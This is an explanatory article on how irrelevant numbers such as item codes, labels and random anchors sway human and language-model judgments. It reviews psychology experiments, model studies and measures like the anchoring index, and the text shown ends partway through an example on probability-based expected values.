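# Anchoring and Irrelevant Numbers in Language Model Judgments

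## What is anchoring, and when is a number irrelevant?

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number on a later judgment. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, and researchers now run similar tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Suppose a prompt gives two identical descriptions of a steel kettle that holds 1.7 litres and boils in four minutes, with "Item 112" under one and "Item 907" under the other, and asks which kettle is better. If a model picks item 907 in 70 out of 100 trials, and each kettle comes first in half of them, only the number or chance can explain the preference, because nothing else differs.

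A minimal pair is two prompts or options that differ in only one feature. In the kettle example, that feature is a displayed number, and the number effect is the change it causes in the probability of a choice. Models also tend to favour the first or last option, which is the position effect. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to show every combination of number, position and label equally often. This is called counterbalancing.

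An anchor is a number that appears before or during a judgment and may pull the judgment toward itself. The unanchored baseline is the answer to the same question without an anchor. In *Anchoring effect*, a chapter on research with people, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack define anchoring as the assimilation of a numeric judgment to a standard considered earlier. They caution that the term describes the direction of an influence but does not explain its cause. The same caution applies to models.

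The judgment can take several forms. A valuation is an amount of money or points that a person or model assigns to an option ("What is this kettle worth?"). A pairwise preference is the option a model chooses out of two, or how often it chooses each over repeated trials. Some designs also allow the answer "no preference". *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does so when a model compares two solutions to a problem, on the grounds that a forced choice between equals only adds noise. For the twin kettles, "no preference" is the right answer, and a model forced to choose can do no better than pick at random.

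Choosing the kettle with the higher tag is not by itself anchoring in the strict sense. An anchor pulls a numerical estimate toward itself, and a choice between two kettles is not a numerical estimate. If the tag raises the amount the model would pay, and that higher valuation determines the choice, then anchoring has occurred. But the model might instead prefer larger numbers in general, or read 907 as the code of a newer product. Choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter would also need to ask for valuations.

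### Four places for a number

In most anchoring research, the number comes before a question whose answer is also a number. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, built a set of such questions in two versions. In one version, the model first answers whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, for example, and then gives its own figure. In the other, an unrelated sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes before a question such as how many kilograms a pelican weighs. Both versions measure how far the answer moves.

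A number can also serve as an option label, the symbol that names an option in the prompt. Labels usually run in order, so the option labeled 1 is also at the top of the list, which makes it hard to tell whether a model favors the label or the position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a lean toward a particular answer symbol, which it calls token-level bias, from a lean toward a particular position. Its test moved the correct answer through positions A to D and found a lean in some models, but could not tell which of the two was responsible. Reversing the labels can separate them. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models increasingly favored the top of the list as the number of options grew, even when the top options had the largest numbers, so the lean was toward position. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language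 Models* (2025) found the opposite in LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images. It favored "1" whether the labels ran 1, 2, 3, 4 or 4, 3, 2, 1. A label can also carry a meaning from elsewhere. *ABCD* (2026) suggests this for the label "X", which people commonly use to mark a wrong answer, and models may similarly read "1" as a rank.

The kettle's item code belongs to a different group, the attributes of an option, which also includes prices, ratings and review counts. Attributes are presented as describing the thing on offer, so the same digits can make it more or less appealing depending on the attribute. "$907" is a reason to buy the other kettle, unless the buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality, while "907 reviews" probably counts in the kettle's favour.

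Finally, the number may itself be the option the model chooses. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) drew 200 numbers between 0 and 999, paired them up, and asked models which of the two they preferred. Using both orders and 50 wordings of the question gave 20,000 comparisons. The larger number won 70 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the model. Blumer and colleagues call such regularities "bias" only in the statistical sense, which seems right, since no answer is wrong. Other studies let the model name any number in a range. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B picked 17 when asked in one wording for an integer from 1 to 30.

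A model that leans toward 907 over 112 when the numbers themselves are the options may ignore both when they are item codes, so the finding of Blumer and colleagues doesn't predict the result for the kettles. It doesn't predict estimates either. If a model's unanchored estimate of some quantity is 500, anchoring implies that 112 will lower the estimate and 907 will raise it. If the unanchored estimate is 50, both numbers should raise it. A preference for large numbers, however, favours 907 over 112 whatever the question, and a lean toward the label "1" would, if anything, favour the smaller number. A result from one of these set-ups therefore has to be tested separately in the others.

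Experiments can also put the anchor in more than one place. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in which one answer option corresponded to the anchor, and compared the model's support for that option with its support for the correct one. This makes the anchor's pull easy to measure. But it also turns an estimate into a choice from a short list, so any bias the model has toward particular labels or positions can affect the result.

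### Random numbers, evidence and hints

A number is irrelevant to a question when knowing it should not change the answer. In *When Relevance Matters*, the psychologists Gloeckner and Englich (2015) similarly distinguish relevant anchors, which give partially valid information about the thing being judged, from irrelevant ones, which clearly do not. The surest way to get an irrelevant anchor is to draw a number at random, because the process that produces it has no connection to the subject of the question. In the best-known human experiment, the number ostensibly came from a wheel of fortune.

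Irrelevant anchors are useful as a test because the correct shift is zero, so an experimenter can detect the effect without knowing the true answer. An informative anchor is presented as evidence about the thing being judged, so some shift is reasonable and the question is how much. The standard example is a house's listing price. Mussweiler and colleagues recount a study in which estate agents valued the same property from a ten-page booklet, which gave a listing price of $65,900 in one version and $83,900 in another. The valuations were higher in the version with the higher price. An agent who ignored the listing price altogether would be discarding evidence, since sellers normally know something about their houses.

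Many numbers fall between these two cases, and researchers have been a little quick to call them irrelevant. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) sort the hints in their prompts into facts (the low and high of Tesla's share price on the previous Tuesday), opinions ("Tom" predicts 60°F, "Sally" predicts 76°F) and irrelevant figures. One figure in the last group is the number of subscribers to an internet forum, 25,200, given before a question about how many upvotes a post there will receive. Lou and Sun say only that this figure is not directly relevant. But a post on a forum of that size will presumably get fewer upvotes than a post on one with two million subscribers, so the figure is weak evidence and a model would be right to use it.

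A harder problem is that a number can be random to the experimenter but look like a hint to the reader. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) casts the model as a manager who must choose an allocation between 0 and 100 percent. The treatment prompt adds one question to the control prompt, asking whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87 percent. A program generated the 87, but the model isn't told this, and a colleague who asks about 87 percent probably has a reason. *Anchoring Revisited* (Grau and Bohner, 2014) describes this as one of the existing explanations of anchoring in people. Participants expect the experimenter to be cooperative, so they assume the number is near the truth. Mussweiler and colleagues accept that people may make such inferences in everyday settings, but point out that people also move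 toward numbers they know to be random or absurd. Treating the number as a hint is therefore one possible cause of the effect, and researchers need to rule it out before calling the effect irrational.

The obvious remedy is to tell the reader where the number came from, as psychologists routinely do and as the slot-machine sentence of Huang and colleagues does in passing. It is less certain that this works. *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) reports an online experiment that varied how much people learned about the process behind the anchor. Fuller information strengthened the anchor's effect on their valuations of goods, contrary to the prediction. One experiment does not overturn the practice, but it suggests that a long explanation of a meaningless number can itself draw attention to the number.

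"Item 907" on the kettle is one of these uncertain cases. An experimenter can assign the two tags at random and swap them between the kettles, so that any remaining difference in choices is an effect of the number. Whether that effect is also a mistake depends on what the prompt allowed the model to infer. If nothing explained the tag, guessing that higher codes belong to newer kettles is not foolish.

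### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or groups of digits. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. Near zero, the model almost always selects the most likely token. At 1, it selects tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and higher values make the probabilities more even.

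There are two ways to measure how strongly a model leans toward an answer. One is to read the probabilities directly, as in *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), which tracks how the whole distribution over possible numerical answers shifts when a high anchor replaces a low one. The other is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Counting is closer to what a user would see, but it can miss small differences. Lou and Sun asked each question 30 times at a temperature of 0.8, and in 78 of 108 cases GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave practically the same number every time. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses counting because chat models' token probabilities may be poorly calibrated. Its model chose four times per prompt and made the same choice every time on roughly three quarters of prompts. The paper's formula converts four out of four into a probability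 of about 0.9, whether the preference is overwhelming or merely solid. Counts like those in both studies could easily miss small effects of a number in the prompt.

The kind of model also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow requests, and a reasoning model has been trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This further training can change how a model handles numbers. Instruction tuning makes models avoid round numbers when they can pick freely, according to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026). Owusu and colleagues found that the internal pathways that carry an anchor's influence transfer less reliably between a base model and its tuned version than between high and low anchors in the same model. A finding about base models is therefore weak evidence about the assistants people use.

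### Model judges, shopping agents and surveys

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts, often the outputs of other models. Research on these judges uses "anchor" in a different sense, which can mislead anyone searching for studies of anchoring. There, an anchor is one model whose answers are compared with those of all the others, a common shortcut that avoids comparing every pair of models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used 22 models and 750 prompts, for which comparing every pair takes 173,250 comparisons per judge and using an anchor takes about 16,500. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that very strong and very weak models make poor anchors. This finding has no bearing on whether an irrelevant number shifts a judgment.

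A model judge's prompt may also contain other stray numbers, such as option labels, earlier scores or identification codes. When developers use the judge's verdicts to rank models or select training data, a small bias repeated over thousands of comparisons can change the outcome. Shopping agents, which are programs that read product listings and choose or buy for a customer, constantly process prices, ratings and item codes, and sellers control some of those numbers.

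Surveys of models' own preferences may be the most vulnerable to irrelevant numbers, because they have no correct answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asks models which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people an autonomous vehicle should sacrifice. It presents each pair in both orders and in four wordings, with repeated samples. If the two people were labeled with numbers, a model's preference for one of the numbers could be mistaken for a moral view, unless the experimenter also swapped the numbers.

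## What do experiments with people show?

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment on irrelevant anchors. Participants watched a wheel of fortune that seemed to pick a random number between 0 and 100 but could stop only on 10 or 65. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that got 10 and 45 percent in the group that got 65.

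A 55-point gap between the anchors thus produced a 20-point gap between the answers, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. But the design is weaker than its reputation suggests. The instructions told participants to reach their estimate by moving up or down from the number on the wheel, which encouraged them to use it as a starting point. The article also gives no estimates from people who saw no number, so we can't tell whether the 10 lowered answers, the 65 raised them, or both.

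People can also anchor on numbers they compute themselves. In the same article, two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there. The product of the first three numbers is 336 in the descending order and 6 in the ascending order.

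### Comparing with people who saw no number

Two decades later, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) added the missing baseline in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They put their questions to a calibration group that saw no anchors, then set the low anchor for each question at the 15th percentile of that group's answers and the high anchor at the 85th. *What have I just done?*, a later article on anchoring and memory, describes one of the questions, which asked for the length of the Mississippi River and used anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. The median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 miles after the high one. Both anchors therefore had an effect, and the 1,930-mile gap between them produced a 1,200-mile gap between the median estimates.

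The river is about 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor made people more accurate. A shift toward an anchor is therefore not necessarily an error, and in a study that scored only accuracy, the 2,000 would have counted as a help. The calibration also shows how little people knew, because if 70 miles was the 15th percentile, roughly one unanchored person in seven guessed 70 miles or less.

Jacowitz and Kahneman also found a similar bias in the first question, which asks only whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor. Since 15 percent of the calibration group's answers lie above the high anchor, about 15 percent of people should say the true value is higher if the anchor has no effect. The actual share is larger. This matters for any experiment that records choices, because an anchor can bias people's answers before they estimate a number.

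Later researchers have mostly kept this design. Mussweiler and colleagues recommend anchors one standard deviation above and below the calibration group's mean, and say that 20 participants who each answer several questions are enough for a dependable result. Even impossible anchors affect people's estimates. People first asked whether Gandhi died before or after age 9 guessed on average that he died at 50, while people asked about age 140 guessed 67.

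Warning people about anchoring does little to reduce it. In another experiment, participants considered a number and then estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. Researchers warned some of them that the number would contaminate their answer and told them to correct for it, but they still gave higher estimates than people who had seen no number. Asking people to think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong has worked better.

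*50 Years of Anchoring*, a preprint of a meta-analysis, pooled 2,603 effect sizes from anchoring studies. Of these, 1,283 compared a high anchor with a low one, and the average difference was 0.824 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a random person from the high-anchor group gives a larger answer than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72 percent of the time. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, reduced the average difference only a little.

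Results varied widely around this average, and about 94 percent of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports that the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it came from a different dimension than the answer (such as kilograms before a question about years), when it was only present nearby, and when people had an incentive to be accurate. The last result is in tension with Tversky and Kahneman's finding about payment. Most of the numbers called irrelevant in this subject meet one of the first three conditions, so the average of 0.824 is a poor guide to how much an unrelated item code will affect a judgment.

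Researchers also don't know whether some people are more susceptible to anchoring than others. When they computed four common susceptibility scores for the same participants, all four had very low or zero reliability. Someone whose answers shifted a lot on one set of questions was hardly more likely to shift on another. Anchoring shows up in group averages, but so far nobody has found a reliable way to measure it in an individual.

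### Prices

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether an arbitrary number changes what people are willing to pay for something in front of them. This would be more surprising than an effect on estimates, which have right answers that people may not know. The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. The purchases were real. A random device decided whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum would count, and the rules made it best for students to state their true maximum.

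Students with digits above the median stated values 57 to 107 percent higher than the others. The averages below are for each fifth of the class, grouped by digits.

| Social security digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Third fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
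| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Every price roughly triples from the top row to the bottom. Within each row, the keyboard is priced higher than the trackball and the rare wine higher than the average one, and over 95 percent of the individual students ranked them the same way. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. People know which of two similar things is better but have only a vague idea of what either is worth in dollars.

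Their explanation is that the first answer constrains the later ones. Suppose a student would find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine, and her digits are 25. She could say yes or no to paying $25, and for whatever reason she says yes. If the average bottle is worth at least $25, the rare one must be worth more, so her later prices will look orderly even though the first was close to arbitrary. An economist who saw only her prices for the two wines would conclude that she had well-defined preferences.

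Ariely and colleagues then replaced the products with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which participants could sample beforehand. They asked some of the 132 participants whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave the rest no anchor. All participants then named the payment they would require for sounds of different lengths. The average was 40 cents after the low anchor, 60 after the high one and 44 with no anchor. Only the high anchor made a detectable difference compared with no anchor. The groups' answers did not converge over nine rounds.

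An auction didn't eliminate the anchor's effect either. Students bid against one another in groups of six to eight, and the three lowest bidders heard the noise and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. The bids within each group converged, but on a level that depended on the anchor. The average payment per sound was 59 cents in groups with a one-dollar anchor and 8 cents in groups with a ten-cent anchor.

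### How well the price effects hold up

Each row of the keyboard figures comes from 11 students, and later experiments have mostly found less anchoring. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated parts of this work. They found some anchoring but a smaller effect than the original, according to a summary on an economics blog, *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015). They used the case to warn against trusting striking first results. The chance that a positive finding is false depends on the significance threshold, the experiment's power to detect a real effect, how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand and how many teams are testing it. If researchers test 100 surprising hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and have a 50 percent chance of detecting each true one, they will confirm about 5 true hypotheses and, at the usual 5 percent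 threshold, between 4 and 5 false ones.

The warning is sound, but it may not fit this case. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), who write the research-methods blog Data Colada, replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones and that Maniadis and colleagues had misread them as a failure to replicate. The same data can fit both descriptions, because a small experiment gives an imprecise estimate. That estimate may be smaller than the original and not be statistically significant, yet still be compatible with the original effect.

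Economists in Amsterdam addressed the dispute with a large sample and a number that nobody could mistake for information. Each of 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice in front of the experimenter to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. The die had almost no effect. Each extra euro on the die went with about 2 cents more on the stated price, with a 95 percent confidence interval from minus 10 to plus 14 cents. In the table above, if the students' digits were evenly spread, each extra dollar of anchor went with roughly 24 cents more for the average wine and 32 cents more for the rare one. Both figures are above the Amsterdam interval, so the Amsterdam result is evidence against an effect as large as those.

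After the same participants traded their bottles with one another, their valuations moved toward those of the other traders. So they were willing to change their valuations in response to other people's opinions of the wine's price, even though they had ignored the numbers from a die.

The Amsterdam team also pooled 19 studies in which valuations had real consequences for participants. Transparently random anchors had no effect on average, though few studies used fully transparent ones. Anchors that were informative, or that participants could have taken as informative, had a sizable effect, especially for unfamiliar things such as unpleasant sounds. Participants could have taken social security digits as informative, since about a third of those in an earlier experiment said they had. The same is true of the randomly generated prices in Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), who did not make clear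 that the random number was unrelated to the product's real price. In a broader meta-analysis of what people will pay or accept, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early studies.

A number probably affects the prices people give when it looks as though it might mean something, and affects them much less, perhaps not at all, when people can see that it doesn't. However, in a 2023 online experiment, fuller information about the anchor's origin strengthened its effect. Until someone explains that result, it is only probable that visibly random anchors have little or no effect.

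### Numbers that are merely nearby

In all these experiments, people had to think about the number because the first question asked them to compare something with it. Someone who sees an item code on a kettle doesn't have to compare anything with it. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that such incidental numbers also act as anchors. In their best-known example, people expected to spend more on a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, although nobody had asked them to compare the price with the name.

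This finding has not held up well. Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020) ran three experiments on whether high and low incidental numbers affect price estimates, and concluded that they probably don't. About 73 percent of the published tests of incidental anchoring report a significant result, but many of those results only just pass the threshold, which suggests that failed tests went unpublished. A statistical model implies that only about 6 in 100 such tests would give a significant result, compared with 5 by chance alone.

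A number therefore seems to influence people much more when the task forces them to consider it. There is no obvious reason to assume the same of a language model, which processes every token in its prompt whether or not a question refers to it.

### Choices

In two of their experiments with noise, Ariely and colleagues also tested whether an anchor can change which of two things a person picks. In one, 90 students turned the first three digits of their social security numbers into a price. Those with higher digits demanded $5.76 on average to hear the sound, and those with lower digits demanded $3.55. The students then ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The anchor had no detectable effect on where they ranked it.

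In the other experiment, students chose between 30 seconds of the noise and 30 seconds with a finger in a tightened vise. Of those whose first anchor was 10 cents, 72 percent chose the noise, compared with 64 percent of those whose first anchor was 90 cents. The difference is not significant, though it is in the direction expected if the low anchor made the noise seem less unpleasant. With 44 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 40 percentage points or more, so it is weak evidence that anchors don't affect choices.

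In another experiment, the anchor did move choices. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people in Berkeley whether they would rather drink a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar or listen to the noise, for one minute in half the cases and three minutes in the other half. Everyone then went down a list of choices between the drink and noises of increasing length. People first asked about one minute preferred the noise up to an average of 82 seconds, and those asked about three minutes preferred it up to 162. Each line of the list was a choice between two options, but the lines differed in duration, which was also the unit of the anchor, so the list worked much like a price scale marked in seconds.

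A prominent number can also steer people toward the worse option when it is relevant to the choice. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. Most preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 percent red, rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48 percent of the time and the second 50 percent. Tversky and Kahneman explain the preference by saying that people start from the 90 percent and adjust too little for having to succeed seven times.

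The closest human parallel to the numbered kettles comes from research on product names. Gunasti and Ross (2010) found that consumers tend to prefer the product with the larger number in its name, such as an X-200 over an X-100, and linked this to a rule of thumb that higher is better. Like the effect of the kettles' item codes, this preference is neither anchoring in the strict sense nor obviously irrational. It is clearly a mistake only when the buyer knows that the numbers are arbitrary or can see that the X-100 is better.

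### Rival explanations

Psychologists have four main explanations for why estimates and prices move toward an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman's is insufficient adjustment. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) summarises a later form of it, in which people start at the anchor and consider values further and further away until they reach one that seems plausible enough. They therefore stop at the edge of the plausible range closest to the anchor. The article adds that people also stop early because they are reluctant to make an adjustment that feels extreme.

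If the insufficient adjustment model is right, people should adjust their estimates in one direction, away from the anchor, and then stop. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* looked for this pattern and found no evidence of it. It recommends discarding the current version of the model but still regards some form of adjustment as the most promising direction for research.

The second explanation is that the comparison changes which facts come to mind. To decide whether a giraffe weighs more or less than 300 pounds, a person briefly imagines a light giraffe and recalls facts that fit, such as its thin legs. Those facts are still fresh when the person estimates the weight. This explanation is supported by the finding that people make the estimate faster after a plausible anchor than after an implausible one, as they would if the comparison had already brought useful facts to mind.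 Direct evidence is more doubtful. An article by Bahník (2021) is titled *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*.

The third explanation is scale distortion, which Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012. In this theory, an anchor changes how people use the scale but not what they believe about the giraffe. Someone who has seen no anchor might think 1,000 pounds is a reasonable guess. To someone who has just seen a much smaller number, 1,000 feels large, so they write down a lower number while picturing the same animal.

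Finally, people may read the number as a hint from the experimenter. This would explain the Amsterdam result, because nobody takes a hint from a die they have just rolled. It fits the result for Gandhi's age less well, since no one could believe that an experimenter was suggesting 140. Ariely and colleagues also tested this explanation by varying the order of anchors. They gave people 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order, each with a different noise. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three numbers, so people who treated them as information should have asked for about the same price. But those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, and those who had started at 10 asked for 45.

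Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing the question that follows the anchor. Suppose people consider a low weight in pounds for a giraffe, then choose which of several vehicles weighs about as much as a giraffe. If the anchor brought facts about light giraffes to mind, they should pick a lighter vehicle. If it only distorted their use of pounds, their pick should not change, but they should give a lower answer when asked for another animal's weight in pounds, such as a hippopotamus's. To test whether people treat the anchor as a hint, experimenters keep the question the same and let people watch the number come from a die.

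Frederick and Mochon ran experiments of the first kind and found that a number changed how people used the scale it was on, but not their related judgments on other scales. The students who demanded more money to hear a noise without ranking it as more annoying fit this pattern. So do two experiments in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, where the anchoring effect disappeared when people answered on a visual scale or chose between two alternatives. This evidence favours scale distortion over selective recall, although few experiments have used choices and some of those are small. For prices, a good part of the remaining effect probably comes from people taking the number as a hint.

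The two remaining explanations predict different results when people choose between two kettles that differ only in their product codes. Choosing a kettle doesn't require giving a number, so if the effect comes from a distorted answer scale, the codes should not affect the choice. If people instead take "907" as a hint about the product, they have a reason to choose that kettle, but that reason should disappear once they learn that someone assigned the codes by rolling dice.

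## How is the pull of a number measured?

Suppose a model estimates how many seats a small theatre has. Its median answer over many trials is 180 after a sentence that mentions the number 100, and 300 after the same sentence with 500 instead. The simplest measure of the pull is the high-minus-low difference, here 120 seats. It needs no unanchored baseline, and a positive value means the answers moved in the same direction as the anchors. But a shift of 120 seats can't be compared with a shift of 3 kilograms on another question, and whether it is large or small depends on how far apart the anchors were.

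One way to remove the units is to divide the difference by the spread of unanchored answers. In *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher (2019) did this with players of a mobile game who predicted quantities such as flight times and share prices. Players could unlock a hint with either a high or a low figure. Yasseri and Reher divided the gap between the two groups' median predictions by the standard deviation among players who hadn't unlocked the hint. If unanchored estimates of the theatre's seats had a standard deviation of 60, the shift would be two standard deviations.

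Jacowitz and Kahneman used percentiles for the same purpose. If 80 percent of people who saw no anchor guess fewer than 300 seats, an answer of 300 gets a score of 80. These scores can be pooled across questions with different units. Both methods assume that unanchored answers vary. If a model answers 200 almost every time, the standard deviation of its answers is near zero, so even a trivial shift will look enormous.

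### The anchoring index

The anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995, divides the difference between the answers by the distance between the anchors. If H and L are the high and low anchors, and M(H) and M(L) are the median answers that follow them, then:

Anchoring index = [M(H) − M(L)] / (H − L)

For the theatre, the index is (300 − 180) / (500 − 100) = 120 / 400 = 0.30. An index of 0 means the two anchors led to the same median answer. An index of 1 means the median answers are as far apart as the anchors, as they would be if the model repeated each number. The index is negative if the higher anchor led to the lower median answer.

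The index compares two gaps and doesn't measure the size of either answer, so an index of 0.30 doesn't mean that the model answered with 30 percent of the anchor. Yasseri and Reher invite this misreading when they describe their average index of 0.61 as an adjustment to "roughly 60 percent of the size of the anchor".

The index has a simple interpretation if each answer is a weighted average of the unanchored answer and the anchor, with the same weight w on the anchor in both cases:

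Answer = (1 − w) × unanchored answer + w × anchor

Subtracting the low-anchor answer from the high-anchor answer cancels the unanchored part and leaves w × (H − L). Dividing by H − L gives the index, which equals w, the weight on the anchor. If the two anchors have different weights, the index is a blend of the two weights.

Researchers usually use medians because a few wild answers can distort a mean. If a model answers 200 in 99 trials and 2,000,000 in one, the mean is 20,198 and the median is still 200. But a median can miss a real effect. Suppose the model always answers 180 after the low anchor, and after the high anchor of 500 it answers 180 in 60 trials and 500 in the other 40. Both medians are 180, so the index is 0, even though the model copied the high anchor in 40 percent of the trials that included it. Looking at the whole distribution helps before relying on the mean or the median.

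### Measuring each anchor separately

An unanchored baseline shows how much each anchor contributed. If B is the median answer with no anchor, the one-sided indices are:

High-anchor index = [M(H) − B] / (H − B)

Low-anchor index = [M(L) − B] / (L − B)

If the theatre's baseline is 200 seats, the high-anchor index is 100 / 300, or 0.33, and the low-anchor index is −20 / −100, or 0.20. The two-sided index of 0.30 is the average of the two, weighted by each anchor's distance from the baseline. Jacowitz and Kahneman's Mississippi question gives 0.58 for the high anchor and 0.68 for the low one. The high anchor moved the median by more miles, but its index is lower because it was also further from the baseline.

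These indices depend on an accurate baseline, because an error in B affects both the numerator and the denominator. If the anchor is close to B, the denominator is so small that the result means little. A baseline prompt that leaves out the anchor sentence also differs from the anchored prompt in more than the number. Owusu and colleagues instead kept the sentence and replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length.

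Some one-sided scores ignore the anchor. Malberg and colleagues use a single formula for 30 different biases. It measures how far the control answer and the treatment answer are from a reference value, then divides the difference between those distances by the larger one. Suppose a model allocates 40 percent of a budget without an anchor and 60 percent after seeing the number 87. If the reference value is the anchor, the distances are 47 and 27, and the score is 20 / 47, or 0.43, the same as the one-sided index. If the reference value is zero, as in most of their tests, the score is 20 / 60, or 0.33, and the same two answers would give that score with an anchor of 62 or 95.

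Huang and colleagues use relative error for questions that follow an unrelated sentence about a number. They pair each anchored answer with an unanchored one and compute:

Relative error = average of |anchored answer − unanchored answer| / unanchored answer

Because of the vertical bars, a shift away from the anchor counts as much as a shift toward it. Random variation also raises the relative error, so on its own it measures instability as much as anchoring. If a model said a pelican weighs either 5 or 10 kilograms, at random, with or without the extra sentence, its expected relative error would be 0.375, well above the 0.2 that Huang and colleagues require before they call a question anchored. They also require a statistically significant difference between the paired answers, which would usually exclude this case.

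### Quantities that span orders of magnitude

Suppose a model estimates a city's population at 20,000 after an anchor of 1,000, and at 50,000 after an anchor of 1,000,000. The anchoring index is 30,000 / 999,000, or 0.03, which suggests almost no pull, although the second estimate is two and a half times the first. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, avoids this by taking natural logarithms, which turn equal ratios into equal distances:

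Logarithmic index = [ln M(H) − ln M(L)] / (ln H − ln L)

Jhang applies the formula to the model's estimates for one question at a time. The formula gives 0.13 for the city. For the theatre, it gives ln(300 / 180) / ln(500 / 100) = 0.511 / 1.609, or about 0.32, close to the ordinary index of 0.30. The two indexes can differ more on real data. The Mississippi medians give an ordinary index of 0.62 and a logarithmic index of 0.48, so researchers should choose a formula before they see the answers.

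The logarithmic index assumes that an anchor multiplies or divides the answer rather than adding to it or subtracting from it. It works only for positive numbers on scales where zero means "none". With anchors of 1°C and 30°C and answers of 10°C and 15°C, the logarithmic index is 0.12, but it rises to 0.18 if the same temperatures are written in Fahrenheit. The ordinary index is 0.17 on both scales.

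Jhang set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. Apart from rounding, this puts the same logarithmic distance between the anchors on every question. The prompts presented the same two numbers once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as figures from a reliable reference source. This gives two indices for each question, and a measure that Jhang calls source selectivity:

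Source selectivity = index for informative anchors − index for irrelevant anchors

A model that follows the reference source and ignores the random generator has high selectivity. A selectivity of zero is harder to interpret, because a model could get it by adopting every number it sees or by reasonably ignoring both sources when it can already answer correctly. Studies therefore need to report the two indices alongside their difference.

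### Expected values from the model's probabilities

The measures so far use answers that a model has written out. For questions about percentages, *Anchors in the Machine* uses the model's probabilities instead. It takes the 101 candidate answers from "0%" to "100%" and computes the probability that the model would continue the prompt with each one. It then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculates:

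Expected value = sum over all candidates of (candidate × its probability)

The shift is the expected value after the high anchor minus the expected value after the low one. Dividing the shift by the distance between the anchors gives an anchoring index.

Suppose a model can give only three answers: 20, 30 or 40 percent. After a low anchor, their probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the expected value is 30 percent. After a high anchor, they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the expected value is 32 percent. The most likely answer is 30 percent in both cases, so the model at temperature zero would write "30%" every time and seem unaffected by the anchor.

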